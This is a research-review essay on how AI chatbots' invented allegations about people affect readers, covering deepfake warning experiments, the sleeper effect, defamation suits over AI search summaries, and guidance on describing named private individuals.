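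Both German cases were requests for quick provisional orders and involved organisations, not private individuals. The Hamburg order cites no evidence about what X users think. The Georgia judge had evidence about only one reader, who was unusually well informed. The courts were also applying a legal standard, under which a judge may decide that a reasonable reader checks such claims even if most real readers don't. That may be a fair way to decide what a company owes, but it doesn't help someone who loses a flat because the landlord was less careful than the law expects.

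### Confessions that never happened

Disclaimers are assumed to make readers doubt a claim and, through that doubt, stop them from relying on it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested both parts of this assumption with deepfakes, realistic AI-made videos of people doing or saying things they never did.

Their first two experiments used a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, admits to taking a bribe. It appears to have been filmed secretly in a bar. The researchers hired an actor to play the scene and made a deepfake by putting another actor's face on his body. A control group saw the real recording with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words. Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes"), with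 0 labelled "impossible to say". They also rated whether the video was a deepfake and explained both answers in their own words.

In the first experiment, with 175 Americans, everyone who saw the deepfake first read a warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", which also briefly explained the term. These viewers gave Carter an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group, a difference of 0.96 standard deviations. They also rated him 1.3 points less suitable for a public position on the same kind of scale. Only 10 of the 75 gave the warning as their sole reason for answering "not guilty" or "impossible to say".

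Of the 75 viewers who saw the warning, 52 agreed that the video was fake, and their average guilt rating was also 0.87. The other 23 must therefore have averaged about the same, so believing the warning does not seem to have lowered viewers' ratings of Carter's guilt. A fake confession is no evidence that he took a bribe, so people who knew it was fake should have answered like the control group.

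This experiment had no group that saw the deepfake without a warning, so it can't show how much the warning helped. The second experiment, with 275 Americans, added that group, a general warning ("Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos"), and versions of each condition with the real video. The third, with 223 people in Britain, used a new story in which Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, tells her followers that someone saw her eating meat. An AI system generated the deepfake from a three-minute recording of the actor telling an unrelated story.

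The table shows how many people in each group judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video and warning | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake, no warning | not tested | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Fake, general warning | not tested | 62.5% | not tested |
| Fake, specific warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real, no warning | not tested | 89.7% | 83.3% |
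| Real, general warning | not tested | 82.1% | not tested |
| Real, specific warning | not tested | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Control | 12.0% | 10.4% | not tested |

In the second experiment, the specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect on guilt ratings. The average rating was −0.29 in the control group, 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning, and 0.62 among those who saw it with the specific warning. Across the three experiments, 84 of the 159 people who saw the deepfake with a specific warning still relied on it.

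The evidence from people who accepted that the video was fake was weaker in the later experiments. In the second, 47 such people had seen either warning, and their average of 0.43 was only just significantly higher than the control group's. In the third, there were 30 such people, and they averaged 0.67. That experiment had no control group, so Clark and Lewandowsky could compare this average only with the midpoint of the scale and with people who had seen the real video.

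### A fake inside a story

The main difficulty with these experiments is that John Carter is fictional, so participants had to imagine both that he was real and that a video of him was fake. Some may have forgotten that the video was fake and judged him as they would a film character, who can be guilty in the story even though an actor plays him. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, and that inattention to the structure of the task may explain part of the effect.

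They add that no participant's written explanation suggested this kind of confusion. That is some reassurance, but perhaps not much, because someone who wrote "He admitted that he took the money" could have been either ignoring the warning within the story or describing the plot.

The researchers' exclusion rule may also have inflated the effect. To stay in the first two experiments, people who saw the confession had to remember where Carter said the money was hidden, which he revealed in the last few seconds. Someone who read that the video was fake and stopped paying attention would have failed this check. The researchers removed 29 people for failing it in the first experiment, and the warned group ended up with 75 people, compared with 100 in the control group. If most of those 29 came from the warned group, its results apply only to people who watched the video closely despite the warning.

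Neither problem is likely to explain the whole result, but together they make the remaining 37% an uncertain estimate of how much viewers would still rely on a video after a warning in real life. They matter less for the comparison between warned and unwarned viewers, because both groups watched the same fictional video and mostly faced the same check.

### A witness who was not there

Unlike a false confession, most allegations come from someone other than the accused. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) used a deepfake of a witness. Its 1,250 British participants read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run that had badly injured a mother. The briefing included statements from her family and from a local politician, Christian Whittaker, who promised that the culprit would be caught. Most participants then watched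 the deepfake, which looked like a clip from a local podcast, in which a woman said she had recognised Whittaker at the wheel. A control group read only the briefing.

Before watching the clip, half of the viewers read a stronger warning than the one about Carter. It said that someone had flagged the video as a deepfake and that they should therefore expect its content to be untrue. The warning stayed on screen for at least five seconds, so viewers could not skip it.

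The warning lowered a combined guilt score by about 0.76 standard deviations, a large effect. But people who had read it still thought Whittaker guiltier than the control group did. Judging from the paper's test statistics, the warning removed roughly two fifths of the clip's influence.

In a second experiment, with another 1,250 people, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. When she was introduced as a doctor, the warning removed about a third of the clip's effect. Discrediting her without a warning removed about two fifths. Doing both removed about half, but those viewers were still about one standard deviation above the control group. The warned viewers of Carter's fake confession were also about one standard deviation above their own control group.

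The experiment was large enough to show that the warning reduced belief less when the witness already seemed disreputable. This is partly because viewers believed her less to begin with. Some viewers may also have judged the clip by her fraud convictions or medical degree, as they would judge a real witness, without asking who had made it, even though her background is irrelevant if she never said the words.

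Spearing and colleagues were somewhat surprised that so much influence remained, because people usually discard a withdrawn accusation well when they form an impression of someone. They suggest that the accident left a gap, since Whittaker was the only suspect and without him participants could not say who drove the car. This fits the gap account of the warehouse fire. If that account is right, a warning should work better when a chatbot has invented the crime itself, but nobody seems to have tested this.

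Whittaker is a politician, so he isn't a private individual by the usual definition. But participants knew nothing about him beforehand, which matters most for belief. As in the experiments with Carter, the fake clip is part of a fictional story. However, the control group had the same story without the clip, so the comparison at least shows that the clip made people suspect him, not his presence in the briefing.

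### A general warning against a specific one

The disclaimer under a chat window is a general warning that some answers are wrong, and it doesn't identify which ones. The warnings that removed a third or more of a deepfake's effect in these experiments were mostly about a particular video, so they are weak evidence of how the usual disclaimer affects readers.

Only Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment compared general and specific warnings directly. The general warning did not make people more likely to think the video was a deepfake. Their average rating on that question was 0.18, against 0.27 with no warning and 1.88 with the specific warning. Puzzlingly, the general warning still lowered the guilt rating almost as much as the specific one did, to 0.73 compared with 0.62.

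Clark and Lewandowsky think the general warning made people less certain of everything they saw. Someone who answers "impossible to say" when asked whether a video is fake can still become less willing to convict a man based on the video. Another possibility is that the specific warning was better but the experiment was too small to show it. Each group had only 34 to 40 people, and the confidence interval for the difference in guilt ratings runs from 0.40 standard deviations in favour of the general warning to 0.52 in favour of the specific one.

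Other research mostly favours specific warnings over general ones. Clark and Lewandowsky cite a 2020 study in which a "rated false" tag on a story reduced belief more than a general warning did. Spearing and colleagues conclude from earlier work that general warnings do little or nothing to help people spot deepfakes.

Even if a general warning can work as well as a specific one, the general warning in this experiment had advantages over a chatbot's disclaimer. It appeared immediately before a single video, began with "WARNING" in capitals, and came with an explanation. A regular user has seen the notice under the chat window hundreds of times, including with recipes and holiday plans that turned out to be fine. In the byline experiments on tax cuts, ChatGPT's own disclaimer made no detectable difference.

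Readers have good reason to make little of a general notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes." It is true of a system that is wrong once in a thousand answers and of one that is wrong half the time, so a reader who already knew that chatbots make mistakes learns nothing from it and has no reason to change his mind about the answer in front of him. Riehl received a much more informative message, in which ChatGPT told him that it could not open the document it went on to summarise. This was close to a specific warning. The Georgia court treated it and the standing disclaimers as parts of the same warning, which weakens the decision as a precedent.

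### "Made by AI" or "false"

Some specific labels tell readers how an item was made, and others tell them whether to believe it. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by Clark and Lewandowsky, takes the first approach by requiring anyone who uses an AI system to produce a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial.

For a video, the first kind of label nearly implies the second. If software generated the recording of Carter's confession, he did not make that confession on camera, and the recording is worthless as evidence. (He may still have taken the bribe, so even a reader who fully accepts the label should go back to not knowing instead of concluding that he is innocent.)

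Readers can't tell from an AI label whether a text is true, because the label applies equally to an accurate summary of a court judgment and to an invented conviction. It helps them only to the extent that they know how often AI text is wrong. Chatbot users already know that an AI is writing the answer, so the label is close to useless to them, though it could help someone who finds the same text on a website.

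Labels also have another limit. In a 2025 study by Wittenberg and colleagues, described by Clark and Lewandowsky, telling people that online content was AI-generated reduced their belief in it but had little effect on how likely they said they were to engage with it, for example by sharing it. A reader who doubts an accusation but passes it on would do the accused person more harm than one who half believes it and tells no one.

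A label that says "false" seems to have more effect, as it did in Altay and Gilardi's study of headlines. The warning about the podcast clip told viewers both that the video was probably a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely to be false. Viewers didn't have to infer the second point themselves, but no experiment seems to have tested whether stating it makes a difference. This warning removed a smaller share of the effect than the plainer one about Carter did, though the stories, questions and participants also differed.

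Somebody has to know that a claim is false before they can label it "false". Fact-checkers can establish this for a viral headline. But when a chatbot claims that a private individual once stole from an employer, that person and the employer may be the only people who can say whether it is true, and the company running the chatbot does not know that the claim exists. If its system could reliably recognise invented claims, it could leave them out instead of labelling them.

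### What a warning costs true claims

Warnings can also make people doubt things that are true. In the second deepfake experiment, people who watched the real confession rated Carter's guilt at 2.18 with no warning and 1.49 after the general warning. The warning removed about 28% of the real recording's effect, compared with 58% of the fake's.

Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings because they spread distrust without telling people what to distrust. Without a warning, people found the fake and real confessions equally convincing. After the general warning, they rated the real one about three quarters of a point more convincing. The warning may have made them look more carefully and notice the faults in the fake. However, this pattern was not statistically reliable, and the general warning did not make people any better at saying which video was fake.

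Whether a general warning does more good than harm depends on how many of the claims are false. Suppose, hypothetically, that a chatbot reports 100 criminal convictions, of which 90 are real. A warning that leads readers to dismiss 30% of the claims, true and false alike, would protect 3 innocent people but also lead readers to ignore 27 real convictions. If 90 of the 100 were false, the same warning would protect 27 innocent people and lead readers to ignore 3 real convictions. The second case is probably closer to the truth for private individuals about whom a model has no data, and the first is probably closer for people in the news, but a standing disclaimer uses the same words for both.

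A specific warning avoids this problem only if it is on the right item. The researchers also put the deepfake warning on the real video. In the second experiment, people then leaned towards thinking the video was fake, and 66% relied on the confession instead of 90%. This gives someone caught on a genuine recording an opportunity to escape blame by calling it a deepfake, which legal scholars call the liar's dividend. The false label had much less effect in the vegan influencer's case. People still tended to think her real video was real, and the drop in her guilt rating could have been due to chance.

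People evidently relied more on what they saw than on the warning. In all three experiments, most of those who correctly identified the deepfake mentioned something about the video itself, such as a visual defect, and fewer than half mentioned the warning. The podcast experiment hints that such judgments can be unreliable. British participants found the fake witness more convincing when she had an Indian accent than when she had a British one, and Spearing and colleagues suspect this is because listeners were better at noticing faults in the accent they knew.

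Warnings can also affect trust in nearby information. People who had read the warning about the podcast clip also placed less trust in the voiceover that introduced the witness. Spearing and colleagues review other studies that find the opposite effect, where labelling some false items makes people assume that unlabelled ones are true. If that happened with a chatbot that marked some of its claims about people as unverified, readers would find an unmarked invented claim more believable than they do today.

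### How much of this applies to text?

Nearly all the figures in this section come from videos, and a chatbot's written accusation could plausibly influence readers either more or less than a video does. In a video, the viewer sees and hears a man appear to incriminate himself. A paragraph saying that he took a bribe is less vivid, and it is second-hand even if true. On that basis, a warned reader should find text easier to discard.

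Text gives readers fewer signs of fakery than a deepfake video does. Many participants confirmed the warning by spotting faults in the video, such as a blurred jaw or an odd voice, but an invented conviction is as fluent as a real one. Warnings on text are also usually weaker because they are general, familiar and easy to overlook. The experiments put a specific warning on its own page or directly before the video. Spearing and colleagues point out that people may not even notice the labels that platforms use.

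In the few experiments with text, as in those with video, people were still influenced despite a label or warning. AI labels did not make policy messages less persuasive, and readers who trusted ChatGPT less after a warning about it were still swayed by its article. Clark and Lewandowsky also cite a study in which telling people that a language model had written some moral advice did not significantly change how far they followed it. None of these texts accused anyone, so the size of the effect for accusations is unknown. A standing disclaimer probably reduces the influence of a written accusation less than a specific warning reduces that of a fake video, because the disclaimer gives the reader much less information.

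People can also share AI-generated text without its warnings. Riehl was using ChatGPT himself, so he saw its response that it couldn't open the link. If he had copied only the final summary into an email, a colleague would have read a confident paragraph falsely reporting that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement, with no disclaimer and no sign of the earlier failed attempts.

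## What do readers remember after days and weeks?

In most of the experiments described so far, participants judged the accused person within an hour of reading about him. A neighbour or employer may not think about an allegation again for weeks, and by then they will have forgotten some of what they read. The accused person benefits if they forget the allegation, but if they remember it and forget that it came from a chatbot, or that someone retracted it, he may be worse off than on the day of the retraction.

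### A claim without its source

Psychologists distinguish memory of what someone learned from source memory, which is memory of where, when and how they learned it. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the leading account of source memory, in which people work out where a memory came from using the details that come with it, such as what they saw, where they were and how they felt. When these details are too faint, people rely on cues such as how familiar the content seems. A chatbot's answers all appear in the same window and in a similar tone, so they probably leave few distinctive details.

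Forgetting the source can make a reader more suspicious of the accused man even if she reasons well. If she knows that the chatbot had no data on him, her estimate of his guilt should stay at the initial 1% from the earlier example. If she later remembers only that she read the claim somewhere, she may reasonably treat it like one from her usual sources, which could raise her estimate to 17%.

### The sleeper effect

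During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues measured how an army propaganda film affected soldiers' opinions. They questioned some soldiers five days after the film and others nine weeks after it. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks. Hovland's team called this delayed increase in persuasion the sleeper effect. Their first explanation was that people reject a message from a source they distrust, then forget the source but remember the message.

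In 1951, Hovland and Weiss tested how a source's trustworthiness affects agreement over time. They used articles on topics such as antihistamines and atomic submarines, which they attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. According to Kumkale and Albarracín's *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), people at first agreed more with the trustworthy sources. Over time, agreement with those sources fell, while agreement with the untrustworthy ones stayed the same or rose slightly. But participants could still remember the untrustworthy sources when asked, so Hovland and Weiss revised their explanation and proposed that people remember the source but no longer connect it with the claim. This resembles the idea that a corrected claim can come to mind without its correction.

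Other researchers had trouble reproducing the effect, which *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) calls "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate". In that paper's long series of experiments, the effect appeared mostly when people learned of a reason to doubt the message after reading it, not before. Pratkanis and colleagues suggested that the message and the reason for doubt act like two opposing messages, and that the influence of the reason for doubt fades faster.

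Applied to an allegation and its retraction, this idea can be written as a simple formula:

harm after t weeks = A × 0.5^(t/a) − R × 0.5^(t/r)

Here A is the drop the allegation causes in the person's rating, R is the amount the retraction restores, and a and r are the half-lives of those two effects in weeks. Suppose the allegation lowers someone's rating by 1 point and the retraction restores 0.8, leaving 0.2 points of harm. Suppose also that the allegation's effect halves every four weeks and the retraction's every two. (These half-lives are invented.) The harm rises to about 0.3 points after two weeks, is still 0.3 after four, then falls to 0.2 after eight and 0.06 after sixteen. If both effects halved every four weeks, the harm would shrink from the start.

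So a sleeper effect and eventual recovery can both occur. With these figures, a researcher who measured the harm on the first day and again after two weeks would find that it had grown, but one who took the second measurement after eight weeks would find no change.

### How large it is, and when it appears

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets in which researchers had measured persuasion at least twice, about 18 days apart on average. The table shows how agreement with the message changed between the two measurements.

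| What people received | Change in agreement (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Message with a reason to trust it | −0.21 |
| Message alone | −0.11 |
| Message with a reason to doubt it | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |

Agreement with doubtful messages rose slightly, but it rose just as much among people who had received no message, so on average there is no sign that doubtful messages became more persuasive. Their effect didn't fade, while the effect of trusted messages did. If the same is true of allegations, a reader who at first believes a friend more than a chatbot will treat their claims more alike after a few weeks.

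Agreement with doubtful messages rose over time by about 0.25 standard deviations when the reason for doubt came after the message and people were well placed to think about it, because they had read it more than once, knew the subject or had a stake in it. Subtracting the 0.08 leaves an increase of 0.17.

The reason for doubt also has to reduce the message's influence at first, or there is no lost influence to regain. In an experiment published in 1978, Gruder and colleagues followed an article arguing for a four-day working week with a disclaimer. The disclaimer at first cancelled the article's effect almost exactly, and agreement later rose by 0.44 standard deviations. Another article, which argued for a ban on left turns at red lights, still had some influence immediately after its disclaimer, and agreement with it did not rise later. In a second experiment, no more than 6% of any group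 recalled the disclaimer or other reason for doubt at the later test.

These conditions fit a retraction better than the standing notice under a chat window. A retraction comes after the allegation and usually works well at first. In the meta-analysis, notes telling people that the message was false led to a later rise of 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 for messages from untrustworthy sources. Part of this difference is due to timing, because the notes always came last. A chatbot's standing disclaimer seems to have little effect in the first place, so forgetting the disclaimer would hardly increase readers' belief in the allegation.

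The sleeper effect is probably smaller for allegations against strangers. The messages in these studies averaged about 500 words and five arguments, and a good argument can still convince someone who has forgotten who made it, but a bare allegation has only its source to support it. The rise was also just 0.05 when people knew little or a moderate amount about the subject, as is usual for readers of claims about a private individual. The studies were also small, typically with 27 people, mostly students, in the group given a reason for doubt.

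### Repetition wears off

The strongest reason to expect an allegation to fade is that people forget it. In the studies that Kumkale and Albarracín reviewed, people remembered considerably less of the message's content at the second test than at the first, whether or not they had trusted the source.

The extra credibility that a claim gains from repetition also fades. In *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021), British adults sorted 64 trivia statements by topic. On each of four occasions, they then rated a different quarter of these statements, mixed with new ones, from 1 ("definitely false") to 7 ("definitely true"). The researchers analysed data from 567 people.

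| Time since first reading | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

The effect of repetition on belief shrank by over 40% after a day and by about four fifths after a month. Henderson and colleagues point out that it should have grown over time if people believed repeated statements because they had forgotten where they first read them. The decline fits processing fluency better, because a statement is easiest to read when one has just seen it.

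An earlier meta-analysis found no link between the delay and the size of the effect, but it mostly compared studies that used different materials. Henderson and colleagues tested the same people at every delay, which makes their result more convincing. The exact figures may not carry over to other claims, though. Hassan and Barber found a much larger effect after a week.

Trivia is also easier to forget than a crime. Readers have no reason to think again about the length of a galactic year, but someone who reads that a neighbour is a thief will be reminded of it whenever they meet. Each reminder may partly restore the effect. The decline in the table is probably a better guide when the reader never encounters the accused person again.

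### Two politicians and a week of recovery

The most relevant evidence on AI-made material over several days concerns deepfakes of two politicians. Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiment in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021 and report it in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*. Petrova (2026) describes it for the psychology news site PsyPost in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*.

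More than 3,000 adults took part. Some watched a genuine political speech, while others watched a deepfake. The American deepfake falsely showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one falsely showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigration. Some participants first read general advice on spotting false news, and some read a point-by-point fact-check straight after the video. The researchers questioned everyone at the start, two days later and again three days after that.

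Participants found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, yet they still thought worse of the politicians. The fact-checks reduced belief in the videos further but did not repair the politicians' reputations, and the general advice had almost no effect. In the United States, seeing the deepfake twice damaged Pelosi's reputation more but did not make the video more believable. By the last survey, most of the damage had disappeared in both countries.

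Petrova gives no figures for the damage or the recovery, so it is unclear how much damage remained after it had "largely faded". She calls the study a week long, although the surveys she describes covered only five days. Five days is too short to rule out a sleeper effect, which researchers have usually looked for over weeks. The experiment also wasn't a good test of a sleeper effect, because the fact-checks did not initially restore the politicians' reputations, so there was no benefit that could fade.

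The recovery may not extend to private individuals. The damage was greatest among the politicians' own supporters, who had thought well of them for years and could return to that opinion. They could also have seen the real Pelosi or Buma in the news that week. A reader who knows only that a man supposedly cheated his partner has no earlier opinion of him to return to. Cohen and colleagues detected no recovery over two days in opinions of invented candidates, whom participants hadn't known beforehand either.

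*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025) tested the effects of fabricated scandals involving sex, corruption or prejudice with 2,085 participants. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage to the innocent politician's reputation and in some cases eliminated it. Fake videos caused substantial damage, but text-only fakes did not. That is encouraging for people accused in a chatbot's text, though written accusations did harm politicians in Cohen and colleagues' experiments.

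Whether people falsely remember the event itself may also depend on the format. In an experiment that PsyPost describes in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, 6% of participants falsely remembered a made-up political event after reading about it. The share was 14% after homemade audio or video deepfakes and 25% after a more polished one from a paid service.

### Do people remember that it came from an AI?

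Some readers don't register the source even while they are reading. In the online experiment *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, researchers told some participants that an AI had written the text they were reading. When asked during the experiment, 58.5% of these participants said that no source had been given. Of the 159 who said there was one, 135 correctly named ChatGPT or AI in general. So only about 35% of the participants shown the label correctly identified the source. Many of the others probably never noticed the label, rather than noticing it and then forgetting.

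A user who types a question into a chatbot almost certainly knows that a chatbot is answering. The experiment by Zindulka and colleagues is closer to a test of whether she still knows this a week later. Its 184 participants thought of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, then wrote a sentence about each solution. They did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot. About a week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with ones they had never seen.

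Participants recognised 87% of the sentences they had worked on. But when asked whether they had used the chatbot, they answered correctly for only 66% of the ideas and 73% of the sentences, where guessing would give 50%. They also overestimated their accuracy. The next table shows how often the study's statistical model predicts a correct answer about the source of an idea.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea |
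|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | Participant alone | 92% |
| Participant alone | With chatbot | 64% |
| With chatbot | Participant alone | 38% |
| With chatbot | With chatbot | 79% |

When participants had put a chatbot's idea into their own words, they usually remembered the idea as their own. Something similar could happen to a manager who reads a chatbot's allegation and summarizes it in her notes. A week later, because the notes are in her own words, she may take the allegation for something she found out herself.

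This comparison is loose. The participants were remembering their own work, not something shocking about another person, and they had to choose only between themselves and the chatbot. The study doesn't show how well people can tell a chatbot's claim from a friend's or a website's. People might remember the source of an allegation more easily because it is more surprising than an idea about plastic waste. But Cohen and colleagues' memory tests suggest that surprise may help people remember the claim more than the information around it.

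Readers can retain a warning for at least a few days. *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) showed people a genuine political speech falsely labelled as disinformation. The label made the speech less credible, and still did so three days later. The "disputed" tags on invented tweets seemed to fail much sooner, perhaps because participants in that study had many faces and headlines to remember.

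### One allegation over a month

Suppose a manager asks a chatbot about a job applicant, and it falsely states that he once cheated a business partner. A few minutes later, she reads a clear correction. She hires someone else for unrelated reasons and forgets about the applicant. A month later, a friend who may rent a flat to him asks her what he is like.

The table follows her opinion of him, assuming that the allegation alone would lower her rating by 1 point on a seven-point scale.

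| Time | Likely state of her opinion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| She reads the allegation | 1 point lower | Assumed, but within the range measured for written accusations against an invented man |
| She reads the correction | 0.20 to 0.25 points lower | Measured for invented people, with no AI as the accuser |
| Two days later | Still slightly lower | Measured for invented politicians |
| One week later | She may be unsure where the claim came from | Inferred from people's memory of their own work with a chatbot |
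| One month later | Between 0 and 0.4 points lower | Inferred |

The lower figure for the last row applies if the remaining harm disappears, as most of it did for Pelosi and Buma. The upper figure applies if none of it does and a sleeper effect adds more. In the experiment where John was falsely accused of kicking his dog, 0.31 points corresponded to about 0.4 standard deviations, so the net sleeper effect of 0.17 standard deviations is about 0.13 points. Adding this to 0.25 gives 0.38. Even then, more than half of the correction's benefit would remain. Without a correction, the harm would start at 1 point, and only forgetting would reduce it.

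What a reader tells her friend may matter more than her rating. If she remembers the whole episode, she can say that a chatbot made something up about the man. But she may remember only that there was some trouble over money, and pass that on as a friendly warning. No experiment here has tracked an AI's allegation as it passes from a reader to someone else. Participants in the Dutch diary study believed nearly all the gossip they heard, so her friend would probably believe her. The friend would have no reason to apply whatever doubts he has about chatbots, because as far as he knows, the story came from her.

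## What should a model say about a named private person?

A correction from the chatbot can do little once the manager has passed the story on to her friend, so the model's first answer matters a great deal. Because few experiments have tested how a model should answer questions about a stranger, most recommendations have to rely on research into accusations made by people, a handful of lawsuits and some arithmetic.

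### Why a later fix seldom helps

A newspaper can print a correction where many of its readers will see it, but a chatbot answers each person in private, and that person may never reopen the conversation. Suppose 100 people read a false allegation and a correction reaches ten of them. If the correction removes 80% of the damage among those ten, roughly what corrections did in the experiments on John, it removes 8% of the total. Reducing the number of such allegations the model makes by 10% would prevent more damage than that.

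Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot company that keeps users' conversations could find everyone who received the allegation and add a correction to each of those conversations. But it would have to search private chats for the accused person's name, which raises another privacy problem.

Complaining to the company may not stop the allegation. James Keene, an author whose work as an FBI informant inspired the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. He alleges that in 2025 they falsely stated that he was serving a life sentence, in one version for murder. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the September ruling that let most of his case proceed. According to his complaint, the murder claim appeared when someone searched for his net worth, so even readers who didn't suspect him of anything could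 come across it. Keene complained three times, and Google allegedly apologised and blamed its AI each time.

Keene filed an amended complaint against Google on 14 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that the false statement about a life sentence reappeared in June 2026, almost a year after his last complaint. Other summaries, from July and September, allegedly added gun dealing, which he denies, to a real drug conviction that has since been expunged. None of these allegations has been proved, and Google had not responded to the new complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it.

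If Keene is right, the likely reason is that the system writes a new summary for each search. Removing one bad summary doesn't change the system that produced it, and a filter for the exact sentence would miss a reworded version. Keene is a limited public figure under American law, and he has a lawyer and friends who told him what they saw. A private individual would be less likely to find out that the claim had returned.

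Reason's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) quotes Starbuck alleging that Google's AI products had spread falsehoods about him for nearly two years and were still doing so. In the Munich case, Google did not correct its false claims about two publishers even after they sent a cease-and-desist letter, according to ASIS (2026), an association of security professionals. The court's order may work better because Google faces fines of up to $285,000 if it keeps spreading the claims (*Google found responsible for AI generated search results*), but few private individuals can afford to get such an order.

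### Errors that come back through published text

A false claim can also spread when someone publishes a chatbot's answer on a website and a second model uses it as a source.

Liu (2026) simulated this in *When Generated Information Returns* by having four language models write short articles about twelve facts, such as where NASA had held a briefing. In every round, the models received a mix of accounts, most of them inaccurate. In one condition, they also received two articles from the previous round, while in the other they received more of the original material instead.

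By the fifth round, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim when the models had read earlier articles, compared with 85 of 96 when they had not. Yet the number that endorsed the claim fell from 22 to 14, as the models increasingly attributed it to other people. This combination is bad for an accused person, because hedges like "people say" gave the targets of gossip very little protection.

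The increase was small, and one model, Kimi-K2.6, accounted for six of the seven additional articles. The false claim was very common in both conditions because the models kept receiving it from outside accounts. Liu then removed the false detail from some of the earlier articles before the models read them, for example by replacing the wrong city with "one location". This made almost no difference to how often the falsehood came back, since the outside accounts still contained it. Removing a false detail from later copies is therefore unlikely to help much while the original page stays online.

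The simulation involved no allegations and no human readers. The models always received some accurate accounts of the NASA briefing, but private individuals may be worse off in this respect. If a chatbot made up the only page about a man's supposed fraud, a model that searches for him will find nothing to contradict it. Liu suggests asking whether an article needs the disputed detail, which seems a sensible test for a summary about a private individual too.

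### When the model has no information

If a model has no data on someone, it should say it has no reliable information about them. This recommendation has the strongest support because it doesn't depend on how readers behave. An invented allegation isn't evidence of guilt, so it can only mislead. The recommendation also seems achievable, since the better of the two models compared earlier rarely guessed when it lacked the answer.

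It is safer for a model to say "I have no reliable information about him" than "There is no evidence that he committed a crime". The first sentence describes the limits of the model's information, while the second could do the same kind of harm as the headlines denying Mafia links.

Often the model has some information, but not enough to be sure. It then needs a threshold for deciding when to mention an allegation. Suppose that mentioning a true allegation does an amount of good B, that mentioning a false one does an amount of harm C, and that the allegation has a probability p of being true. Mentioning it does more good than harm only if

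p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

If a false allegation does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, the model should be more than 90% sure before making one. If it does 99 times as much harm, the threshold is 99%. Nobody can measure the benefit of a true claim (B) or the harm of a false one (C) exactly, but the formula shows why an accusation of fraud needs much better support than a claim about someone's birthplace. It also shows what is wrong with tests that don't penalize wrong answers. They set C to zero, which makes any guess worth making.

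### Checking that it is the same person

A model that finds a real court case still has to establish that the case concerns the person the user asked about. Suppose 200 adults in a country share a name and one of them has a conviction for fraud. If the model knows only the name, the chance that the user asked about the person with the conviction is 1 in 200.

Now suppose the convicted man lived in the same town as the man the user asked about, and that one in 50 people with this name lives there. About four of the other 199 would also live there, so the chance that the two are the same man rises to only about 20%, and a model that said they were would probably be wrong. If the year of birth also matches, and one in 50 would match by luck, the chance rises to about 93%, assuming that town and age are unrelated.

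The matching details have to appear in the source itself. If the user mentions a town and the model adds it to its account of the case, the account looks like a match but confirms nothing.

The Munich case shows what can happen without this check. According to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), Google's summary cited a law firm's warning notice about another company as if it concerned the publishers. In Keene's case, each summary allegedly cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statement. The false details may have come from the story of the suspected serial killer he informed on, in which case the summaries swapped their roles, but this is a guess.

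Such cases are good evidence that these mistakes happen but weak evidence of how often. If a model cannot tell which person a source is about, it can say that several people share the name and that it is unclear which one the user means. ChatGPT eventually did this for Holmen.

### A real case and its outcome

When the case is real and concerns the right person, the model still has to decide how to describe it. "Police charged him with fraud in 2019" may be accurate, but it misleads readers if a court acquitted him in 2021. "A court acquitted him of fraud in 2021, according to the local newspaper" gives the outcome first and names the source.

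The evidence for this wording is reasonable but indirect. People tend to forget a "disputed" tag while remembering the claim, and in Cohen and colleagues' experiments they remembered accusations better than refutations. If the outcome comes three paragraphs after the charge, a reader may miss it or later copy only the charge into her notes, which is less likely when the two share a sentence. But no experiment described so far compared the two arrangements, and even an immediate refutation did not fully restore politicians' ratings. So if a user only wants to know where someone works, it is better not to mention the acquittal.

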